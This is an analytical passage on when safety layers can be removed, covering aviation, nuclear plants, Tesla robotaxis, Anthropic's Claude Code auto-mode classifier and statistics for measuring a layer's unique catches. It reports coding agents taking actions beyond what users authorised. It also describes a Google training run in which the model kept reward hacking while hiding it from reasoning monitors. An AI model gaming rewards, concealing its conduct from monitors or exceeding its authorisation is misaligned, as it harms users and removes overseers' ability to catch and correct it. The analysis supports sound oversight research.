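The analysts estimate the increase at 0.5 in a million, well within the "very small" range. The change would still probably fail on defence in depth, because a crew would have to do in an emergency what a permanently installed machine used to do. The guide warns against relying too heavily on procedures and human actions to make up for missing equipment, and it requires the plant to keep enough redundancy, diversity and protection against common-cause failures.

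The second test, defence in depth, limits the damage when an input to the risk calculation is badly wrong, as the third row illustrates. Nobody knows how well tired workers would connect a pump in the dark after an earthquake. If they failed half the time, the increase would be nine times the estimate. The diesels' figure could also be wrong, since one flood can disable both.

The second test relies on judgement, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a plant relies "too heavily" on its workers, and an owner may have to keep an expensive pump that adds very little. US policy is moving towards numerical evidence. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC says the whole package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing,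 Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

This would give the calculation more weight at the stage where the owner decides alone. The questions about new kinds of accident don't depend on degree, so they would presumably still apply. But in the pump example, an owner could use its own estimate of 0.5 in a million to argue that it didn't need to ask the NRC.

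### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. The change could let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, given new procedures and training.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether letting one pilot fly alone for part of a flight would be as safe as today's practice, in which two pilots fly together apart from an occasional short nap in the seat. According to EASA, the project also considered a more distant idea, flying large airliners with a single pilot throughout. The risk assessment began in 2021, and its final report appeared in May 2025.

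EASA's assessment concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), present technology couldn't adequately deal with a lone pilot who falls ill, gets tired or dozes off, or with the loss of cross-checking between pilots. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also lists workload and security. It has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots, but it attributes these concerns to EASA's assessment.

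The second pilot is both a second channel, who can fly the aircraft if the other pilot can't, and an oversight layer, who notices mistakes such as a wrong altitude setting. A sleeping pilot can still take over, after a delay to wake up and work out what is happening, but can't check the other pilot's actions, and automation that flies the aircraft well doesn't replace that checking.

The study found that nobody could yet show that one pilot was as safe as two. It didn't find that one would be dangerous, but under EASA's standard the lack of proof was enough to keep the second pilot awake. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency might change its mind if cockpits could manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

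If one pilot in cruise is already safe enough, this approach makes airlines keep paying for pilots they don't need until better cockpits arrive. Airlines also can't try single-pilot cruise on passenger flights, so they can't build the kind of operating record that helped twin-engine aircraft win approval. Simulators and cargo flights could supply some of that evidence.

### What the approvals have in common

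In the ocean-flight and single-pilot cases, a regulator judged the evidence rather than the companies that would save money. Twin-engine aircraft had to build up a service record first, and EASA commissioned the single-pilot study itself. Nuclear plant owners can decide for themselves only where the effect is minimal. The 737 MAX also had an outside regulator, but Boeing's employees did most of the certification work, and the FAA's engineers couldn't question a change they hadn't heard about. An independent decision does little good unless the firm has to report the change in a way that makes the lost protection obvious.

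All three approvals also start from a stated standard for how safe the system must be after the layer is removed. Tesla applied its parity test only after removing the parking sensors. No US agency had to approve the removal of radar in advance, because carmakers certify their own vehicles.

In none of the three cases is a low failure rate enough to justify removing a layer. Airlines have to look for causes that could stop both engines, and nuclear plants have to keep separate protections even when the calculated risk is tiny. EASA looked at what the second pilot contributes besides the ability to fly. Boeing, by contrast, considered a failed sensor mostly in isolation, and so missed that the same fault would activate MCAS and confuse the pilots who were supposed to stop it.

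The rules for ocean flying have the best provisions for what happens after approval. They set the threshold for a review in advance, using a quantity the airline already records, so nobody has to argue after a bad year about whether the results are worrying.

### Where software is different

An engine that has run for 250,000 hours is much the same machine the next day, but a software update can change how a system fails, so a good record with last month's version is weaker evidence about this month's. The FAA spent 22 months reviewing one set of changes to the 737 MAX. A company that releases new software every few weeks couldn't wait that long each time, and would need to decide which updates are big enough to require reassessing whether a layer can be removed.

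Engines also tend to fail one at a time, while a software flaw is present in every copy. If an update makes a fleet of cars misread a certain kind of truck, they all start misreading it at once, and a shutdown rate averaged over 12 months would be slow to reveal the problem.

Failures are also harder to count in autonomous systems. A pilot knows when an engine stops, but a missed hazard often leaves no trace, so a firm has to define errors and search for them before it can calculate an error rate. Nuclear risk models depend on knowing the important ways equipment fails, but nobody can write a complete list of failures for software that learns from examples.

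In some respects, it is easier to test whether a layer can be removed from software. A firm can rerun recorded inputs with the layer switched off and see what gets through, whereas an airline can't repeat last year's flights with one engine fewer. The firm can also keep the layer running without letting it intervene. If the results are bad, it can switch the layer back on within hours, provided it has kept the layer working.

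## Which oversight layers are being removed from AI systems?

Companies are mostly removing the people who watch or approve an AI system's actions in real time. Tesla has removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, no longer asks many users to approve each command its coding agent runs. Anthropic replaced that approval with a software check and published a test comparing the two. Tesla now relies on its driving software and remote staff, and has published very little about how well either makes up for the monitor.

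### The monitor in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car in Austin. In the San Francisco area, the employee sat in the driver's seat. Employees in both places had a kill switch for emergencies, as Hawkins reported in *Tesla robotaxis spotted on public roads without safety monitors*.

Austin monitors were a weaker safety layer than the ordinary driver of a supervised Tesla because of where they sat. A person behind the wheel can steer around a hazard or pull onto the shoulder, but a monitor could do little more than stop the car. Stopping in fast traffic has its own dangers, and at 40 mph the car travels about 27 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time.

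Elon Musk said Tesla used the monitors only because it was being "paranoid about safety", not because the software needed them. Tesla could have tested that claim by counting how often monitors stopped a car and working out what would have happened if they hadn't. It doesn't appear to have published such a count.

Tesla withdrew the monitors gradually. It began testing empty cars in December 2025 and started carrying passengers without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Only "a few" cars ran this way at first, but Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the share would grow (Claims Journal, 2026). Following a report by Electrek, The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) described some monitors riding in vehicles behind the robotaxis instead. A person in a following car can see how the robotaxi is driving but has a poorer view of the road ahead of it. *Tesla's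 Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors by 20 August.

Removing monitors from only a few cars at first was sensible, because Tesla could easily have put them back. It could also have compared cars with and without monitors in the same city during the same weeks. Tesla hasn't published that comparison, and public crash counts are too small to show whether removing the monitors affected safety.

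Once the employee is gone, passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bear the physical risk. Tesla owns the cars and runs the service, so it should bear much of the financial risk.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars still get help from remote operators, who step in when a car meets a situation it can't handle. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these operators. His office found wide variation in their qualifications, their response times and how many of them worked overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Tesla was the only company that said it let remote staff control the vehicle, and that Waymo was the only one with staff abroad.

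As that title indicates, the companies wouldn't give the most useful number, which is interventions per mile. A firm that replaces an employee in the car with one in an office may have reduced its need for people by a lot or hardly at all, and that number would show which.

The SAE standard on driving automation distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the car, from remote driving, in which the person steers, brakes and accelerates. Remote driving gives the person more control but makes safety depend on a video link that can lag or drop out.

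Neither arrangement fully replaces a monitor. A monitor can react to a pedestrian the car has missed. A remote operator usually steps in after the car has stopped or requested help, and the car won't request help with a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Unless Tesla's staff also watch the cars continuously, spotting hazards is left mainly to the same software that the monitor was checking.

The federal crash reports also make remote driving hard to track. Motorhead found that in two of the five reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes with a remote employee driving, Tesla didn't list a remote operator in the driver field, so the remote driving is mentioned only in the written account. In all five, Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged.

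### A car with no controls to take over

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. Tesla hoped to expand the service to other cities soon, according to Arab News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026).

Removing the controls makes it much harder to bring back a human driver. If Tesla's Model Y robotaxis performed badly for a month, Tesla could put employees behind their wheels the next day. A police officer could also move a Model Y that was blocking a fire engine. In a production Cybercab, an employee could at most press a stop button, and anyone steering the car would have to do so remotely. Tesla can still slow the cars down or take them off the road, and the words "permanently attached" do not rule out temporary controls in test vehicles.

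NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day the service began. Tesla had certified the Cybercab itself and told the agency that it met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA is examining how Tesla reached that conclusion, including how much it relied on deciding that some standards don't apply. Many standards assume a human driver. If a carmaker decides that a rule about mirrors doesn't apply to a driverless car, it can skip the rule without showing that something else gives the same protection.

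NHTSA's inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency could find that Tesla certified the Cybercab improperly, but the inquiry isn't designed to show whether Cybercabs crash more often than cars with manual controls. NHTSA first asked for sworn answers by 30 September, then gave Tesla another 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). As of 23 October, the agency had not announced that it had found a violation.

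Tesla also hopes to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, although Musk expects the company to keep most of them. A private owner could then bear some of the financial risk that Tesla bears as the operator, without any more control over the driving.

### What Waymo and Aurora published

Waymo published a 43-page safety report in October 2017, a month before it announced it was running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The report described Waymo's design and testing methods but did not include the number of failures its safety drivers had prevented.

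That count came three years later, in October 2020, the month Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Schwall and colleagues at the company published data on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever the operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone. The researchers counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated.

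The 29 simulated contacts are roughly the number of collisions that only the operators prevented, or about one every 210,000 miles. The number isn't exact, because the simulation relied on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. Waymo published it after it had already driven 65,000 miles without an operator, so the public couldn't have used it to judge the first removal of operators. Tesla hasn't released a comparable number for its monitors.

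Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora then regularly told investors how much of the case was complete. It finished the case before it began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and released a report on its safety methods around the launch. Outsiders could see what Aurora meant to prove, but not most of the evidence or how often its safety drivers had been needed.

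A few weeks after the launch, Aurora again put a person in the driver's seat, moving up an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker Paccar had asked for this because the truck contained some prototype parts. He said that the observer wouldn't drive and that the truck didn't need one to be safe.

This shows that somebody other than the developer can insist on restoring a layer. It isn't evidence that Aurora's safety case was wrong, because an observer who doesn't drive may add little protection. Paccar's name was on the truck, so a crash could have hurt its reputation or brought a lawsuit even if Aurora's software was to blame. Tesla makes both its cars and their driving software, so it has no such partner to satisfy.

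### Asking permission for every command

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete a database or publish a company's private files. The user was originally the oversight layer. Anthropic had the agent ask for the user's approval before it changed a file or ran a command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands are harmless. But many users were also switching the prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those users had a rule broad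 enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled altogether.

Approval prompts take time and attention, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds a day. At five seconds each, 200 prompts take about 17 minutes, and the agent sits idle if it needs approval while the user is away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who "hated babysitting approval prompts". One of them now runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but still reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

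In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default replacement for approval prompts in new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. The classifier is a program that sorts the agent's actions into those to allow and those to block. Harmless operations such as reading a file skip it. A fast filter checks every other action and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

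In Anthropic's earlier account, the fast filter alone would have mistakenly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. Adding the slower check cut that to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore accepted roughly five more misses in those 52 cases to avoid about 810 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions. Because the sample of dangerous cases was so small, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

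In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

### What the people caught

To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While the testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the numbers caught only by the testers and only by the classifier, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

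| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The catches unique to each layer matter more for deciding which to remove. Using both layers would have stopped 943 commands on this test. Removing the person would have lost only six of those catches, while removing the classifier would have lost 800.

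The two layers weren't independent, either. People rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If the two layers' mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those.

Fatigue explains some of the testers' poor performance. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed the same.

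This is much better evidence than any carmaker discussed here published before removing a layer. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted something, though they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also used commands whose danger was clear from the commands themselves. A developer may do better when the danger depends on something only the developer knows, such as which of two similarly named databases holds the customers' records.

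Data from real use suggest the same, but are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Other tests gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test with a miss rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. That test varied how clearly the user had worded the request and how much damage a mistake could do, and 142 of its 253 actions went beyond what the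 user had authorised. It used an agent running an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and included many unclear requests, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. A single miss rate therefore can't describe the classifier, and a firm would have to test it on the kind of work its own staff do.

The classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. This doesn't remove blind spots that both models learned in training. An attentive person is a more independent check, but few people in the experiment paid attention.

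Anthropic still leaves some decisions to people. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People seem to give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves.

Oversight used to depend on users' attention, whereas Anthropic now pays for the computing that runs the classifier on the affected plans. If the classifier misses something, the loss still falls mainly on the user, the user's employer and anyone whose data the agent exposes. Anthropic benefits when agents run for longer, so it has an interest in the results of its own tests, although it also published the unfavourable numbers. The classifier adds a layer of oversight for people who had already switched off the prompts.

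### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS that could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, which many people never saw, and could find them guilty if no satisfactory answer came back in time. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

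The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of 40,195 fully automatic findings, 85% (about 34,000) were wrong, according to figures that IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018. Of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44% (about 10,000) were wrong. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings.

Human involvement may have helped more than the drop in the error rate from 85% to 44% suggests. Out of every 100 automatic accusations, 85 were false. If employees started with the same mix and kept all 15 sound accusations, a 44% error rate would mean they rejected about 73 of the false ones and kept only about 12.

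That calculation probably makes the employees look better than they were. The agency didn't assign them cases at random, and they may have received the ones in which the claimant had replied, which would be easier to judge. The 44% is also terrible in itself, and a person who only glances at a computer-generated accusation before passing it on is a very weak safety layer.

Still, the contrast with the coding prompts makes sense. Most of MiDAS's accusations were wrong, so an employee who checked a few would soon have found a mistake and had a reason to keep checking. Dangerous commands are rare, and a developer can approve hundreds of prompts without seeing one. An employee in Michigan could also get new information by phoning the claimant or the employer, while the developer had little information that wasn't available to the classifier.

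The agency had stopped having an employee judge cases before it accused people, and left them to appeal afterwards. Claimants bore the risk of a wrong accusation when they had lost their jobs and could least afford a lawyer. The state eventually refunded about $21 million.

### Losing a layer by accident

A company can also weaken an oversight layer without meaning to. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to search that reasoning for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

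In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by still taking them and not mentioning them.

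Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

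If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Software that read the reasoning perfectly would have missed one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small, and the effect might be stronger or weaker in other models.

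Nobody outside Google bore any risk, because the run wasn't part of any model Google released. In a released model, the risk would have fallen on users who trusted the monitoring. Nothing replaced the lost protection, and no cost saving was involved. As with Boeing's G-force condition, the loss was a side effect of another change. It was harder to spot than a missing radar, because the model still wrote out its reasoning and a monitor could still read it. Google could measure the damage only because it had a separate way to find hacks in the solutions themselves.

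## How much data would show that a layer is not needed?

A good safety record is weak evidence that a system doesn't need one of its layers, because that layer may be what kept the record good. Before removing the layer, a firm needs to know how often it alone prevented harm, and how much harm it prevented each time. Measuring this takes far less data than comparing death rates, but the result can become outdated when the system or its surroundings change.

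A system's overall record isn't enough to show that a layer is not needed, as Tesla's supervised cars illustrate. They have driven about 10 billion miles, and Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles, according to Electrek. That rate describes the software and the driver together. Suppose, for simplicity, that every collision begins with a software mistake. If drivers correct nine in ten of those mistakes, the software alone would crash every 530,000 miles, slightly more often than the average US driver by Tesla's figures. If drivers correct 99 in 100, it would crash every 53,000 miles. The collision record would be the same in both cases, so another 10 billion supervised miles wouldn't reveal which is correct.

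### Counting what only the layer caught

A count of unique catches would tell them apart. The expected cost of removing a layer is:

harm added = rate of unique catches × average harm each one prevented

Failures that every layer misses get through with or without the layer in question, so they don't affect the result. This helps because they are the hardest failures to find. If the layer also causes harm, for example through false alarms, the firm can subtract that harm from the layer's benefit.

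A layer's count of failures that no other layer catches has to be weighted by harm, because two layers can have the same count even if one prevents scraped bumpers and the other prevents deaths.

### What a run of zeros can show

Suppose a firm checks n trips and finds no unique catches. If the true chance of one per trip is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a radar made no unique catches in 1,000 foggy trips, it could still make about one every 333 trips.

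Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating their rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

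The number of miles required grows as roads get safer. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024, it is 250 million. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At 0.99, the requirement would be about 300 million miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million three months later. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July but would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

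A system passes the test only if it drives 275 million miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. It also pools the miles from all its software releases.

Tesla is much further from having enough data. Its driverless robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to 苏扬 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 150 per 100 million miles, more than a hundred times the human rate.

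Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles. On Kalra and Paddock's graph, roughly a million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) adds that the cars must drive in the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it couldn't have ruled out problems on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

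The rule of three also leaves out what engineers knew before the driving began. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post by a safety researcher, argues that nobody would develop a car without prior evidence about its safety, so a better question is how much incident-free driving adds to that evidence. Suppose engineers think a car is equally likely to be almost perfectly safe or to kill someone every 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 73% confident that it is the safe one. If they had started at 90%, they would now be at 96%. The researcher cautions that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

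All these calculations are for a whole car. Counting deaths to measure the effect of a single layer would be impractical. If removing radar raised the death rate by 10%, a firm would need about 150 billion miles of driving with radar and another 150 billion without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Mobileye's square-root argument

Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimated in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* that human drivers have an injury crash about once every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis working five hours a day drives half a million hours daily, so it would still have a crash every day if its cars were ten times as safe as people. Shashua therefore wanted them to be 1,000 times as safe, which means one failure in 50 million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017),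 an earlier Mobileye paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, estimated that validating a car would take more than a billion hours of driving unless developers made further assumptions. Mobileye proposed to reduce the testing by dividing a car's perception into two independent channels.

A further assumption is that the layers fail independently. Mobileye built one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar. Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each subsystem's failure probability only has to be about the square root of the combined target. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives a round-number example in which two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together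 once in 100 million hours.

By the rule of three, a firm needs 30,000 failure-free hours to show that one channel meets the 10,000-hour target. A hundred cars running nonstop could log those hours in under two weeks. If the firm then removes the radar and lidar without lowering its safety target, the cameras alone must meet a 100-million-hour target. Showing that they do would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of nonstop driving by the same hundred cars.

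Software updates make the difference more important. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues that after each update, a car that fuses its sensors before building a model of its surroundings needs hundreds of millions of hours of data, while a separate channel needs only tens of thousands.

Critics doubted that Mobileye's two channels fail independently. An article carried by MacSurfer called the assumptions "questionable", and a column on Smartlab argued that two channels that each fail once in 10,000 miles would fail together far more often than once in 100 million miles. The column also pointed out that Mobileye's channels share one planner, the software that chooses what the car does, so a planning mistake makes both fail.

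The table shows how quickly correlation erodes the result when each channel fails once in 10,000 hours.

| Share of camera failures in which radar and lidar also fail | Average hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

Even in the last row, the radar and lidar are valuable, because removing them makes failures ten times as frequent. But the pair misses its target by a factor of 1,000.

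Testing whether the sensors fail independently requires the driving that the independence argument was meant to avoid. To show that radar and lidar also fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 camera failures, a firm would need to examine 30,000 camera failures and find none in which they did. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours of driving. A firm could find camera failures faster by seeking out fog and low sun, but it would then need to know how common those conditions are in ordinary driving.

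The joint failure rate also depends on the unit of time. Two channels that fail at different moments in the same hour may cause no harm. If the firm counts by the minute instead, the same independent channels fail together only once in 6 billion hours. Counting failures per hazard makes more sense because it directly measures whether both channels missed the same hazard.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which discusses BMW's Level 3 system, takes a stricter position than Mobileye. It concludes that each channel must keep its original integrity level, meaning how rigorously engineers develop and check it, even when other channels back it up. If a firm follows this rule and later removes a channel, the remaining one will be better built, but the firm still has to show that it is good enough alone.

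### A monitor on an AI agent

Suppose a monitor reviews 1 million actions by an AI agent and stops 40 harmful ones. Another check would have stopped 25 of those, so the monitor made 15 unique catches. The 95% interval for the true rate of unique catches is about 8 to 25 per million actions, assuming the catches were separate events. If ten of them came from one faulty script, the firm has less evidence than 15 separate catches would provide.

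The expected loss from removing the monitor depends on the harm that each catch prevented:

| Harm per unique catch | Expected loss per million actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $15,000 | $8,400 to $24,700 |
| $1 million | $15 million | $8.4 million to $24.7 million |

At five cents per action, the monitor costs $50,000 per million actions. It breaks even if a typical catch prevents about $3,300 of harm. A firm that credited the monitor with all 40 stops would overstate its value almost threefold.

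The hardest part is valuing catches that haven't happened yet. Even if none of the 15 catches prevented a disaster, the rule of three means the monitor could still prevent up to three disasters per million actions. At $10 million each, those would add $30 million to the expected loss, far more than the $15,000 in the first row. A million actions is therefore too few to rule out a rare catastrophe, though it is enough to measure common failures.

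### Running a layer silently

The firm can learn that another check would have stopped 25 of the 40 actions by having that check record its decisions without acting on them. The monitor keeps the power to block, so nobody faces any extra risk. Letting the other check block actions while the monitor only records would show what happens without the monitor's protection, but about 15 harmful actions per million would get through.

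Silent running works best when a single decision settles the outcome. Driving is harder to test this way because one decision affects the next. In a replay of recorded data, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video, the surrounding traffic moves but ignores the car. If camera-only software would have braked a second later than the real car did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have responded. Waymo also uses simulations in which traffic reacts, but their results depend on how well they predict other drivers. An AI agent poses the same problem. Once the monitor blocks a deletion, nobody sees what the agent would have done after deleting the file.

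Old recordings may also include few of the conditions the system will face next, such as the first snow of winter or a new kind of coding task. A firm can run updated software on them, but the update might have led the car or agent into situations that the old version never reached. The recordings were also made with the layer in place, which may have changed how people behaved. For example, a developer who knows that a monitor is running may give the agent broader permissions than they would without one.

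### Taking the layer away at random

To find out how people behave without a layer, a firm has to remove it for some of them. It could switch the monitor off in a randomly chosen half of low-stakes sessions, such as those where the agent works on disposable copies of data, and compare the harm in the two halves.

Suppose about 10 harmful actions per million get past both checks, and about 25 get through without the monitor. With a million actions in each group, the firm has roughly a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Silent running could identify the 15 extra actions without letting any of them through, so the main reason to withdraw the layer is to measure changes in behaviour.

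A short trial may not accurately show how users adapt when a monitor is turned off. They might check everything carefully in the first week and stop bothering by the tenth. If the firm doesn't tell them that the monitor is off, they will keep relying on it, and the trial won't show how informed users would adapt.

Low-stakes work may also lack the actions that make the monitor valuable, since an agent can't delete a customer database it can't reach. A software update halfway through the comparison is less of a problem, because it affects both groups. But the result then averages two versions, and the firm may never use the older one again.

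### Planting failures

When failures are too rare to wait for, planted test cases can supply them, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. If a check stops all 300 planted commands, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for commands of that kind.

The share of planted cases that only the monitor stops is a rate per failure, but the harm from removing the monitor depends on the rate per action. Suppose 30% of the planted cases get past the other check but not the monitor, and the agent attempts 50 harmful actions per million. The monitor then stops 15 harmful actions per million that the other check would miss. The firm can measure the 30% with planted cases, but it has to estimate the 50 from real use. If real failures are subtler than the planted ones, the other check may miss more of them, and the monitor could matter more than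 the test suggests.

A set of planted cases becomes less useful over time. Engineers fix the failures it contains, so each new version of the system scores better on it even if the update introduced other faults. New tasks also bring dangers that the set doesn't include. People who expect planted cases may pay closer attention than usual, which makes human review look better than it is. That extra attention may disappear if the firm stops the tests when it removes the monitor.

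### Fixing the margin first

A test that finds "no significant difference" between a system with a layer and one without it doesn't show that the layer is unnecessary. A small enough test will nearly always produce that result, even if the layer is vital. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that removing the layer is acceptable. The firm decides in advance how much worse the system may become, and removes the layer only if the upper confidence bound on the added harm is below that margin.

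Suppose the firm will accept at most 5 additional harmful actions per million, all of similar severity. Removing the monitor with 15 unique catches would clearly exceed that limit. If a monitor has no unique catches in 600,000 actions, the firm can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that removing it would stay within the limit. If a monitor's true rate is 2 unique catches per million, removing it is also acceptable, but the firm needs more data to show this. With 4 million actions, the firm has about a 94% chance of showing it at the same confidence level.

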